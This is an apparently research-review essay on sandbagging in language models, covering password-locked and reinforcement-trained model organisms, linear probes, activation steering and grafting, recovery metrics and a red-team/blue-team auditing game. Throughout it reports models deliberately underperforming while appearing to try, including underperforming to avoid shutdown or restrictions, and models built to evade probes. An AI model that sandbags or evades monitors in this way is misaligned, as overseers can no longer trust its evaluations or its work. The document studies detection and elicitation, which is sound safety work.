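# From Probe Readouts to Full Task Performance in Sandbagging Models

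## Sandbagging models, probes and the measurement of recovered performance

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance by an AI model on a task it is able to do. The term comes from competitive sport, where a player deliberately plays below their real level to gain a later advantage. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) distinguishes two settings in which sandbagging matters. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a model could hide a skill such as hacking to avoid restrictions on its deployment. In safety-critical work, such as security review or alignment research, a model could hold back effort, and the overseer may be too weak to notice.

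Knowing that a model held back lets its developer discount a low score on a capability test, but it doesn't give the overseer of a security review the list of bugs. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that it is holding back, or which answer it favours. They do not yet know whether changing that activity can also make the model write out the proof, program or plan it was withholding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can already underperform on evaluations without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring.

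### Holding back, lacking the ability and refusing

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt cannot supply the skill itself, so a test of a model's French could ask for the work of a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A sandbagging model possesses a capability that it does not exhibit. Under this definition, prompting can hardly ever show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has tried.

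Refusal is easier to tell apart from sandbagging, because a model refuses openly and the evaluator can record it. A sandbagging model gives an answer that looks like a real attempt. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, induced sandbagging by instructing the model to give a wrong answer "while appearing to try". However, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that developers who train a model out of explicit refusals may accidentally teach it to hide its underperformance instead.

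Scores alone sometimes separate a model that holds back from one that cannot do the task. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a respondent who does not know the answers scores about 25%, so one who scores well below that must be finding the right answers in order to avoid them. Clinicians use this principle to catch feigned impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models and reports that small models instructed to underperform drifted towards particular answer positions and did not systematically avoid the correct option. If the correct letters are evenly spread, a model that always answers "B" scores about 25%, the same as a model that is guessing, so its score does not reveal that it is holding back. Tan and colleagues found an extreme case, a trained sandbagger that gave the same letter on every test question.

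### How a transformer produces text

The models in these experiments are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

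Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, as far back as the start of the text, and the feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. They also point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This makes editing plausible. If an early layer adds a component that amounts to "do badly here", and a later layer responds to it, a researcher who can locate that component may be able to change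 it before it reaches the later layer.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model produces its next token. After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the next token comes from that distribution. The vector at the last position determines the distribution, because only that position has access to the whole text so far. Many experimenters therefore record and compare activations there.

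The software then appends the new token and runs the network again. A multiple-choice letter takes one pass, while a 400-token program takes 400, each depending on the tokens already written. Experimenters therefore score models in two ways. In forced choice, they compare the logits of the answer letters without generating text. In free generation, the model writes out its answer and they score the finished text.

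### Probes and white-box access

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, the numbers a network computes inside itself while processing a text. Most probes are linear. To build one, a researcher records the residual-stream vector *h* at a chosen layer for many labelled examples, then fits a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

comes out positive for one label, say "holding back", and negative for the other. The dot product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in *h* by its matching weight and adds up the results. With vectors of only three numbers, *h* = (2, −1, 3), *w* = (0.5, 1, −0.2) and *b* = 0.1 give 1 − 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, so this probe would classify the run as honest. A probe trained on other labels could instead report which answer option the model favours. Either way the result is a number or a label, and computing it leaves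 the model's text as it was.

Researchers can also find a direction that distinguishes sandbagging from honest runs without training a classifier, using a method that takes less compute. They average the activations from honest runs, average those from runs in which the model holds back, and subtract one average from the other to get the withholding direction. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used an activation vector's coordinate along this direction to detect sandbagging. They fitted the direction on grade-school science questions, and it separated held-back from honest runs almost perfectly on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It failed when they had induced the sandbagging by a different method. Researchers can also edit the activations by changing their coordinate along this direction while the model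 runs.

Reading and editing activations both require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal computations. A black-box tester sees only prompts and outputs. Tan and colleagues concede that anyone with white-box access can generally also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, which already brings out hidden abilities. When fine-tuning is possible, activation edits are therefore worth having only if they need fewer resources or fewer correct answers, or reveal something about how the suppression works. Some audits, however, do not allow training. Taylor and colleagues ran an exercise in which one team tried to identify sandbagging models made by another, and in the first phase the auditors could inspect activations but could not train anything.

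### How researchers build test models

Only a few natural cases of hidden ability are known, as Greenblatt and colleagues noted, so researchers make their own. A test model ("model organism" in the papers) is a model that researchers have deliberately given a behaviour to study it.

The quickest way to make a sandbagging model is to write a prompt. Without changing the weights, Tan and colleagues put an instruction to answer wrongly before each question and compared the results with those under an honest instruction. Other prompts give the model a reason to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematics research and told that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. The model did worse than without the warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the system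 prompt gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and says that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to modifications that prevent this. A note then presents harmless questions as part of such a test. Besides giving the model this motive, the prompt tells it to underperform covertly.

Password locks put the behaviour into the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of two kinds of example, where *x* is a problem:

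- *x* alone, paired with a weak model's answer
- password + *x* + password, paired with a strong model's answer

The trained model imitates the weak answers by default and the strong ones when the password is present. For programming problems, the locked model was DeepSeek-7B-Coder and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The researchers first trained Pythia to imitate the strong model, because otherwise Pythia often made no meaningful attempt at the task. They built similar locks for competition mathematics, for explaining what is wrong with code, and for multiple-choice questions.

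Locks with the same name can suppress quite different things. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 240 multiple-choice questions, each shown once with the password and the correct letter as the target, and once without the password and a wrong letter as the target. To undo that lock, an intervention has to change which letter the model ranks highest, whereas undoing the programming lock of Greenblatt and colleagues means replacing a weak programmer's whole style of solution with a strong one's over hundreds of tokens.

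Reinforcement learning can teach a model to sandbag without examples of bad answers. Tan and colleagues rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions and wrong answers to questions with an evaluation cue. They used six phrasings of the cue in training and tested with a seventh, which began "EVALUATION IN PROGRESS". Le and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in the same way. It answered 85% of questions correctly without a cue and 4% with a cue phrasing not used in training. Responding to unfamiliar phrasings is closer to ordinary sandbagging than responding to one secret string, though real evaluations would seldom be labeled so plainly.

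Circuit-broken models start out as password-locked models and receive further training that pushes their internal states off course whenever the password is absent.

### Measuring recovery

When an elicitation method (any method meant to make a model show its full ability) fails to improve a model's poor performance, the method may be weak or the model may lack the ability. A password lets the experimenter tell which, because the experimenter can supply it and see what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its accuracy by at least ten percentage points on some task, with a statistically significant difference over 100 samples. The password could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. Tan and colleagues required a gap of at least 20 points before including a trained model in their experiments. Finke and colleagues instead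 looked for proof of ability in the model's hidden chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. If the correct solution appears there but not in the reply, the model has retained the knowledge it withholds.

With the two accuracies known, researchers can express the effect of an intervention as the share of the gap it closes:

*R* = (edited − locked) / (honest − locked)

Here "locked" is accuracy while the model holds back, "honest" is accuracy when it works properly, and "edited" is accuracy in the locked condition with the intervention applied. If a model scores 80% when honest, 20% when locked and 65% after an edit, the edit has recovered 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, so *R* = 45/60 = 0.75. An *R* of 0 means that accuracy did not change, and an *R* of 1 means that the whole gap closed. *R* can be slightly above 1 if the edited model beats the honest score, and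 it is negative if the edit lowers accuracy.

*R* is noisy when the gap is small. A chance swing of three points moves it by 0.05 if the gap is 60 points and by 0.15 if the gap is 20. The starting accuracy also matters, particularly for models that learned to give wrong letters. If an edit to the reinforcement-trained model of Le and colleagues only made it guess at random among four options, accuracy would rise from 4% to about 25% and *R* would be 21/81, or 0.26, although no skill had returned. Low recovery on such a model is therefore weak evidence of anything. Researchers must also score the edit on questions they did not use to design it. Tan and colleagues kept three separate sets: one of 40 paired questions to find the direction, one of 20 to choose the layers, and one for the test.

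Le and colleagues run two controls for every result, and any study of this kind needs both. One repeats the edit along a random direction of equal size. If the random edit also recovers performance, the gain comes from disturbing the model and is not evidence about the chosen direction. On their reinforcement-trained model, the withholding direction recovered 99% of the performance gap and a random direction recovered 10%.

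The other control is to make the same edit to the model while it is working honestly. Le and colleagues use it to check for damage, since an edit that restores performance in the sandbagging condition but ruins it in the honest one has not isolated the suppression. The control can also reveal gains unrelated to sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single correct demonstration, every sandbagging model returned to full performance, but some models that had never sandbagged also improved. If the edit in the worked case also raised the honest model from 80% to 90%, some of those 45 points might be general improvement rather than withheld skill.

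### Three views on how to recover the skill

Researchers disagree about which intervention can bring *R* close to 1, and about whether *R* would stay there on tasks longer than a single answer. Some think the suppression depends on very few directions in the activations, so changing the coordinate along one of them restores the skill. Finding that direction normally requires examples of the same model working honestly. Others favor adding noise. They argue that deliberate underperformance takes a precise computation, which small random changes to the weights or activations may disrupt before they harm the underlying skill. This method requires no honest examples and no knowledge of where the suppression is. A third group holds that only further training can reliably recover full performance. Fine-tuning has a strong record on password-locked models, but it requires good demonstrations or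 a way to grade the model's attempts, and both become scarce once a model is better at the task than the people checking it.

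## Why a probe's output is not yet a solution

On a multiple-choice test, an accurate probe may be all an evaluator needs. If it shows that a sandbagging model favours option C, the evaluator can record C, whatever letter the model writes. This does not work for a program, a proof or a security review, because someone still has to write the text.

### How much information a label carries

Picking one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits of information. A label on a four-way question therefore carries at most 2 bits, and a verdict of "honest" or "holding back" at most 1. Suppose, by contrast, that a 400-token program has only 50 points at which the writer must pick between two plausible continuations, and that only one sequence of picks works. Specifying that sequence takes 50 bits, since there are about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Most tasks have many correct solutions, which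 lowers the figure, but one label per problem still leaves nearly all the choices unspecified.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass the unit tests. The probe reads the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It reaches an AUROC of 0.88, while prompt length alone gives 0.66. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A developer can use these labels to identify programs that will probably fail, but the labels don't provide better programs.

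An evaluator could instead consult a probe at every choice and keep the continuation that scores higher, but errors would accumulate. If the probe is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 50 choices right in 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of attempts. At 99% accuracy, it does so in about 61% of attempts. Backtracking would help only if the evaluator can tell that an earlier choice was wrong. Training such a probe also requires graded partial solutions.

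None of this rules out activation edits. A password contains no information about how to solve a problem, yet it gets a locked model to write the whole program, because the model produces the solution itself. An edit that switched the model from sandbagging to full effort wouldn't need to contain that information either. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether such an edit exists.

### Choosing among sampled answers

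A probe could still help without any editing if the model writes many attempts and the probe picks the best. Recognizing a correct solution is often easier than producing one, and the arithmetic looks encouraging. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 100, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Scoring the attempts can also take very little compute. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) derives a direction from fifty question-and-answer examples and scores each candidate with one dot product. The score separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.69, clearly better than the probability the model assigns to the answer.

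The 95% figure assumes that every problem has the same 3% chance of being solved. An average of 3% could also come from a model that always solves 3% of the problems and never solves the rest. A hundred attempts per problem would then solve the same 3% as one attempt. If the average came from a tenth of the problems, each with a 30% chance, repeated sampling would solve only that tenth.

Sandbagging models may well be close to the bad case. The more exactly a password-locked model has learned to imitate a weak model, the closer its attempts are to the weak model's. If the imitation is exact, a thousand samples show what the weak model can do in a thousand tries, and they may include none of the strong model's solutions.

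Even when correct attempts are in the pile, picking them out is difficult because they are rare. Take a probe that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts at a 3% success rate, it accepts on average 2.7 correct ones and 9.7 wrong ones, so only about 22% of the accepted set is correct:

0.03 × 0.9 / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 0.027 / 0.124 ≈ 0.22

An attempt the probe accepts is seven times as likely to be correct as one picked at random. If the evaluator has unit tests or a proof checker, narrowing 100 attempts to 12 saves work, but the checker could have tested all 100. Without a checker, the evaluator has 12 solutions, most of them wrong. For 90% of the accepted attempts to be correct, the probe would have to accept only 0.3% of wrong attempts. Taking the highest-scoring attempt avoids choosing a threshold, but a correct attempt then has to outscore all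 97 wrong ones, whereas AUROC measures how often it outscores one. The code-correctness probe cannot rank attempts at the same problem because it reads a vector from the end of the prompt, and that vector is identical for every attempt.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested answer selection on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They used three models that were not sandbagging, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and drew 1,000 answers per question from each. They then trained a linear probe to recognize correct answers and selected the answer the probe scored highest.

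| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer at random | 13.3% |
| Always taking the likeliest next token | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sampled answer | 22.0% |
| Sampled answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Probe's top choice | 23.7% |
| Probe's top choice, with the true answer added to the candidates | 32.0% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

The probe beat every other practical method, but its 2.5-point gain over ordinary decoding was about a ninth of what a perfect selector would have gained. Some of the remaining gain may be impossible for any probe to capture, because a sampled answer can be right by luck.

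In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. For example, one model never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples when asked who makes the Volvo B58 bus, but the probe ranked that answer first once the researchers added it to the candidates. The researchers could add it because they had an answer key, which nobody has for an unsolved proof or an undiscovered security hole.

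### Detecting a state and changing it

If sampling does not bring out the withheld solution, the alternative is to change the activations so that the model writes it. Editing the direction a probe uses may not affect the behaviour, even though that direction is the obvious one to edit. For example, an early layer might write the signal "do badly here" along one direction, *a*, and a copy along another, *b*, while later layers respond only to *a*. A probe trained on *b* would detect the signal perfectly, but setting *b* to zero would not change the model's behaviour.

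Evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether it is in a test, has been a popular candidate because a strategic sandbagger would presumably hold back only when it thinks it is being tested. In 2026 an independent researcher prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to sandbag and looked for the effect of evaluation awareness. The researcher computed a direction for it by taking the difference between average activations under test and deployment framings, using the same question format for both so that the direction would not just reflect formatting. On new framings, the direction distinguished test from deployment with an AUROC of about 0.81. At layer 24, detection was nearly perfect on the original framings (0.99) but fell to 0.64 on new ones, no better than the controls, while earlier layers held up well. A high score on the original framings therefore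 did not reliably show which layer represented the concept.

Steering along this direction had almost no effect on sandbagging. At layer 12, adding from −2 to +2 times the direction moved accuracy by 1.8 points. That was below the 5-point minimum the researcher had set in advance for an effect to count, and no larger than random directions could produce. At layer 24, accuracy moved by 11 points, but the wrong way, and random directions moved it as much. The probe also failed to predict which questions the model would deliberately miss (AUROC 0.54 on 153 usable questions).

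The steering result is weak evidence because the edit was so small that it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and a stronger edit might have worked. The failure to predict individual questions does not depend on the edit's strength, but no probe could have matched both of the researcher's methods for deciding which questions the model was sandbagging. One method used the model's honest answers, the other used added noise, and they agreed on only 54% of questions.

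Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had found much the same in the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When they told the model that it was being evaluated on dangerous knowledge and would be shut down if it seemed too competent, its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Their evaluation-awareness probe had an AUROC of 0.82, but steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

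They also steered the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has an automatically generated label based on the texts in which it is active, and a researcher can turn it up or down while the model runs. The team chose five features with labels related to deception, strategy or testing, five related to expertise and accuracy, and five unrelated controls. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a separate write-up, lists the results for individual features. The accuracies in the table are calculated from its recovery figures.

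| Change to the sandbagging model | Recovery *R* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.6% |
| Feature "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…", turned down | 0.25 | 26.2% |
| Feature "Random selection probability word problems" (control), turned down | 0.26 | 26.9% |
| Feature for Japanese emoticons (control), turned up | 0.22 | 25.0% |
| Added sentences saying that the model is deployed and need not fear shutdown | 0.83 | 51.4% |

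The feature whose label almost defines sandbagging did slightly worse than a feature about probability puzzles. Steering with either one left accuracy within two points of guessing, so it may not have restored any knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues report that features related to deception, testing and multiple-choice answering tended to rank near the top, but they concede that steering may have only added noise. With five features per group and no random directions for comparison, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

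Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model does not use its representation of evaluation when it sandbags on these questions. But in the last row of the table, telling the model in words that it was not in an evaluation restored most of its accuracy. Either the model responds to its situation through some other direction, or the promise that it would not be shut down worked as a counter-instruction.

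A feature's label is an unreliable guide to the feature's effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in a small Qwen model labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate it most. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate positive setting, the model began to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At the highest setting the disclaimers disappeared, although the label implied that turning the feature up would produce more of them.

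Steering models towards competence has not reliably improved their performance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test on Gemma-3-12B that amplified three features associated with reasoning. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 26.7% before steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% afterwards. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) studies six diffusion models for code, which refine a whole draft in repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Probes could read information about correctness in every model, but steering gave no dependable gain. These were honest models, so they may have had no withheld skill to release. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) still argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines as a steering tool.

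### Probes in an adversarial test

In the experiments so far, nobody had built the models to confuse a probe. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, changed that in their auditing game. A red team of three or four people submitted five models, and a blue team of similar size had to say how likely each was to be sandbagging and on which tasks. To win outright, the blue team had to give both sandbagging models a probability of at least 90%, give each benign model no more than 50%, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training, 80 for a second phase with training, and a small trusted model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison.

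Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The red team trained Cedar to underperform broadly by matching the small trusted model's next-token probabilities unless a password was present. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the text describing its tools. Among the benign models, Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options (as did Oak), Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the small trusted model padded with layers that did nothing. Under the rules, the red team could not train models directly against probes, but it could add habits that it expected to mislead the probes.

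The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and in the first phase it correctly classified one of five models. It wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

The probes had given the right answer about Cedar. The team trained them on the difference between a model told to play an honest character and one told to play a dishonest character, with a true or false statement after each instruction. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks. The researchers later confirmed that the scores fell when they supplied the password, and that this difference remained after they accounted for whether Cedar's answers were correct. One result that did not fit was at noughts and crosses, where Cedar scored as more deceptive when it played well than when it blundered.

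The probes failed on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was unlocked. The blue team caught this in advance and discarded those probes, because prompting Oak to sandbag did not raise its probe scores. Double negatives and repeated options set off false alarms in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple looked suspicious because the blue team had calibrated its probe on a small set of ordinary conversations, and it no longer did when they used a larger, more varied set. After the game, the researchers trained probes on sandbagging itself, using transcripts from the small trusted model. These probes also missed Oak, and they missed Cedar on one set of reasoning tasks.

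The probe detected one of two sandbaggers, which is too small a sample to give an error rate, and the red team had built both to be hard to catch. The blue team's distrust of the probe was reasonable at the time, since it could not tell that the alarm was true for Cedar and false for Maple. If it had trusted the probe, it would have known that Cedar was withholding something, but it still would not have had Cedar's better programs or puzzle solutions. The researchers got those by using the password or by training on a correct demonstration, while adding random noise to the weights gave smaller and less consistent gains.

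### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Even an honest model can write a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one inside it, so this mismatch alone does not show that a model is holding back. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model gave the wrong value from a list of about 50 candidates, a probe on its final layer could still read the right value 74% of the time. The effect was weaker in *Legible Failures* (2026), where probes on 14 models recovered the right option on wrongly answered trials at a median rate of 29%, compared with 12.5% by chance. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar failure in decisions about whether to call an external tool, with most errors arising after the model had internally represented the right decision.

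Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared a probe with free-text answers on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's written replies flagged 45% of the hazards. The 53-point gap the researchers report between knowledge and action is overstated. AUROC and the share of hazards flagged are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other means little. The scoring program also missed replies that recommended urgent action in the third person, and a better program raised the share of hazards flagged to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task, because one physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that recognized only the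 source of a message would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

Their attempts to correct the model are more informative, because they scored it the same way before and after each edit. Clamping twenty hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder changed none of the 144 outcomes. The best method added the difference between average activations on caught and missed hazards. At high strength, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. This direction differed from the one that best distinguished hazardous from harmless messages. Their cosine similarity was only 0.50, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones.

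In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for one such failure, which they call the Knowing–Using Gap. They fine-tuned models on new facts, for example that a certain protein is expressed in embryos and that a certain drug targets it. Then they asked questions that required both facts, such as which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos. Across two subject areas, the six models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that combined them.

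The researchers suspected that the facts were in the wrong layers. To test this, they copied the residual-stream vectors at the name of the entity in the question from one layer to another in the same model, then let the run continue. This added no outside information. In Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on chained biomedical questions rose from 12% to 50%, while copying vectors from an unrelated fact gave 19%. Across all the models, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The copies that worked moved vectors from earlier or later layers into the middle layers, where the model seems to combine facts. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layers. Asking the 7B model to reason step by step, without any edit, already gave 39%.

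Dai and colleagues then changed the training so that an entity's middle-layer representation moved towards its later-layer one. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no edits at run time.

A sandbagging model already has a working route from its knowledge to its output, which it uses when given the password or the honest instruction, so removing the suppression should be enough. In the Knowing–Using Gap, there is no suppression to remove, and an edit has to supply a connection that training never made. The recovery measure *R* doesn't count the performance lost to this missing connection, because it takes the model's own honest score as the ceiling. An edit with *R* = 1 on a sandbagging model would still leave any unconnected knowledge unused.

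In a test model, researchers can use the password to tell which of the two problems is present. A developer studying an unfamiliar model may find a correct answer inside it but a wrong one in its output. That developer has no password to try, and the probe reading would look the same for either problem.

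## The view that editing one direction restores the skill

A password lock depends only on whether the prompt contains the password. Some attention heads detect the password, and the residual stream has to carry the result to later layers, which choose the answer. If the stream carries the result as a value along one direction, a researcher could overwrite that value, and the later layers would respond as if the password were present, without any other edits.

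Editing one direction can restore a skill only if the model still has it, and there is strong evidence that test models do. Le and colleagues installed their password locks by training adapters, small add-on matrices that adjust a model's attention layers, on only 160 to 240 questions. That is enough to teach a habit but unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of school science. Their largest locked model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 98 percentage points lower without the password than with it, so its locked accuracy on four-option questions was at most 2%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model could still identify the correct answers.

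The edit also cannot supply the answers, because it writes the same values into the activations for every question, while the correct letter varies. If the model didn't know the answers, a constant edit could at best make it favour one letter, which would be right about a quarter of the time. Any accuracy above that has to come from the model's own knowledge.

### Finding the withholding direction

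To find the withholding direction at one layer, Le and colleagues run about 40 questions in both conditions and record the residual-stream vector at the last token of each prompt. Dividing the difference between the two averages by its own length gives a vector *v* of length 1:

*v* = (honest average − locked average) / |honest average − locked average|

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an honest average of (4, 3) and a locked average of (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate of any activation *h* along *v* is the dot product *h*·*v*, which is 4.8 for the honest average and −0.2 for the locked one.

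Because both sets contain the same questions, the subtraction cancels most of the information about subject matter. Any consistent difference between the two conditions remains, including the presence of a password. The direction may therefore mix the signal for sandbagging with information about what triggers it.

Each layer has its own direction, so "one direction" is shorthand. To estimate how many distinct directions there are, Le and colleagues stacked the directions from all the layers they studied into a matrix. They then computed an effective rank from its singular values σ, which measure how far the set extends along each independent axis:

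effective rank = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

The formula gives 1 if all the directions lie on one line and *n* if they spread evenly over *n* axes. For five models with 18 to 29 layers in the set, it gave values between 3.7 and 7.0. In their main experiments they edited five layers, using one direction at each. In 28 of 33 runs on locks without circuit breaking, Tan and colleagues closed at least 70% of the gap by editing a single layer.

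### Three ways to change the coordinate

Once researchers have *v*, they can edit an activation *h* in three ways while the model runs. In the table, α is a strength that the experimenter picks, and *t*\* is the average coordinate in honest runs.

| Operation | Edited activation | New coordinate along *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | *h* + α*v* | *h*·*v* + α |
| Ablation | *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* | 0 |
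| Reference graft | *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t*\**v* | *t*\* |

The last column follows from taking the dot product of each edited activation with *v*. Since *v* has length 1, *v*·*v* = 1, and the graft gives *h*·*v* − *h*·*v* + *t*\* = *t*\*. Ablation is the graft with *t*\* = 0. All three operations leave the part of *h* at right angles to *v* unchanged, and that part should contain most of the information about the question.

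Ablation uses zero as the "off" value of a behaviour. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) pointed out that nothing justifies this, since typical activations can lie far from zero and the usual level of a behaviour in a network is seldom "none". They proposed setting the coordinate to a value measured from examples, which Le and colleagues later called a reference graft, and used this method to control refusal in ten models. In one of these, the recurrent network RWKV v5, ablation reduced the output to random characters, while the graft kept the text fluent.

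Additive steering has a different weakness, because its result depends on the coordinate's starting value. A shift that brings a locked run to the honest value will push an already honest run far past it. Editing several layers makes this worse. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so later additions in overlapping directions increase the total shift, whereas a graft sets the coordinate to its target each time. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that additive steering moved 29% to 43% of test examples in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to find the vector. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual training examples pointed in similar directions. Those tests concerned other behaviours, and a graft might not have fixed the problem, since the cause may be how later layers respond to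 the change.

Additive steering can still have large effects. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The researchers told the model to answer harmful requests dishonestly, gave it school maths problems reworded to sound harmful, and counted wrong answers to problems it could otherwise solve. They took a direction from a probe trained on honest and dishonest statements of fact, and added a multiple of it at every token the model generated. This cut the share of these wrong answers to 5% or raised it to 96%, depending on which way they steered. The effect was smaller when the model had to choose openly between lying, refusing and complying, with dishonesty falling by 22% or rising by 27%.

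### The threshold between the locked and honest values

Le and colleagues looked for the point at which a password-locked Qwen2.5-1.5B switches from wrong answers to right ones. At the layer they examined, the coordinate was −28 in the locked condition and +68 with the password, a distance of 96. They set it to values in between and measured accuracy on held-out questions. Accuracy stayed at the locked level for the first part of the range, rose steeply, and levelled off near the honest value. The midpoint of the rise came 61% of the way along, at about +31:

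−28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ 31

Most of the rise took up about a third of the distance, or some 31 units.

Ablation sets the coordinate to 0, which is only 29% (28/96) of the way from locked to honest, too early for accuracy to have risen much. It recovered about a quarter to a third of the gap on this model (26% in the paper's text, 34% in its main table). The graft sets the coordinate to +68, well past the rise. Additive steering with α = 96 would also bring a typical run to +68, but α = 50 would bring it only to +22, still below the midpoint. An experimenter who tried only α = 50 might conclude that steering does not work.

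When a prompt induces the sandbagging, the honest value is close to zero, so ablation and the graft are nearly the same edit. Le and colleagues prompted five models to sandbag, and recovery ranged from 24% to 100%. Three of the five had lost 14 percentage points or fewer, so their recovery percentages are unreliable. The model that recovered 100% had lost only four points. Of the two models with larger losses, Llama-3-8B recovered 91% and Llama-2-7B recovered 24%.

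A steep rise in accuracy does not prove that the network contains a switch, though Le and colleagues call the lock a thresholded gate. Forced-choice scoring depends only on which letter has the highest logit. The correct letter's logit could rise gradually as the coordinate moves, and accuracy would still stay flat until that logit passed the others. Accuracy would then climb quickly if this happened at similar points on most questions. Plotting the logits against the coordinate would help distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. The distinction matters for longer outputs, where a partial change at each token might improve a solution slightly without making it correct.

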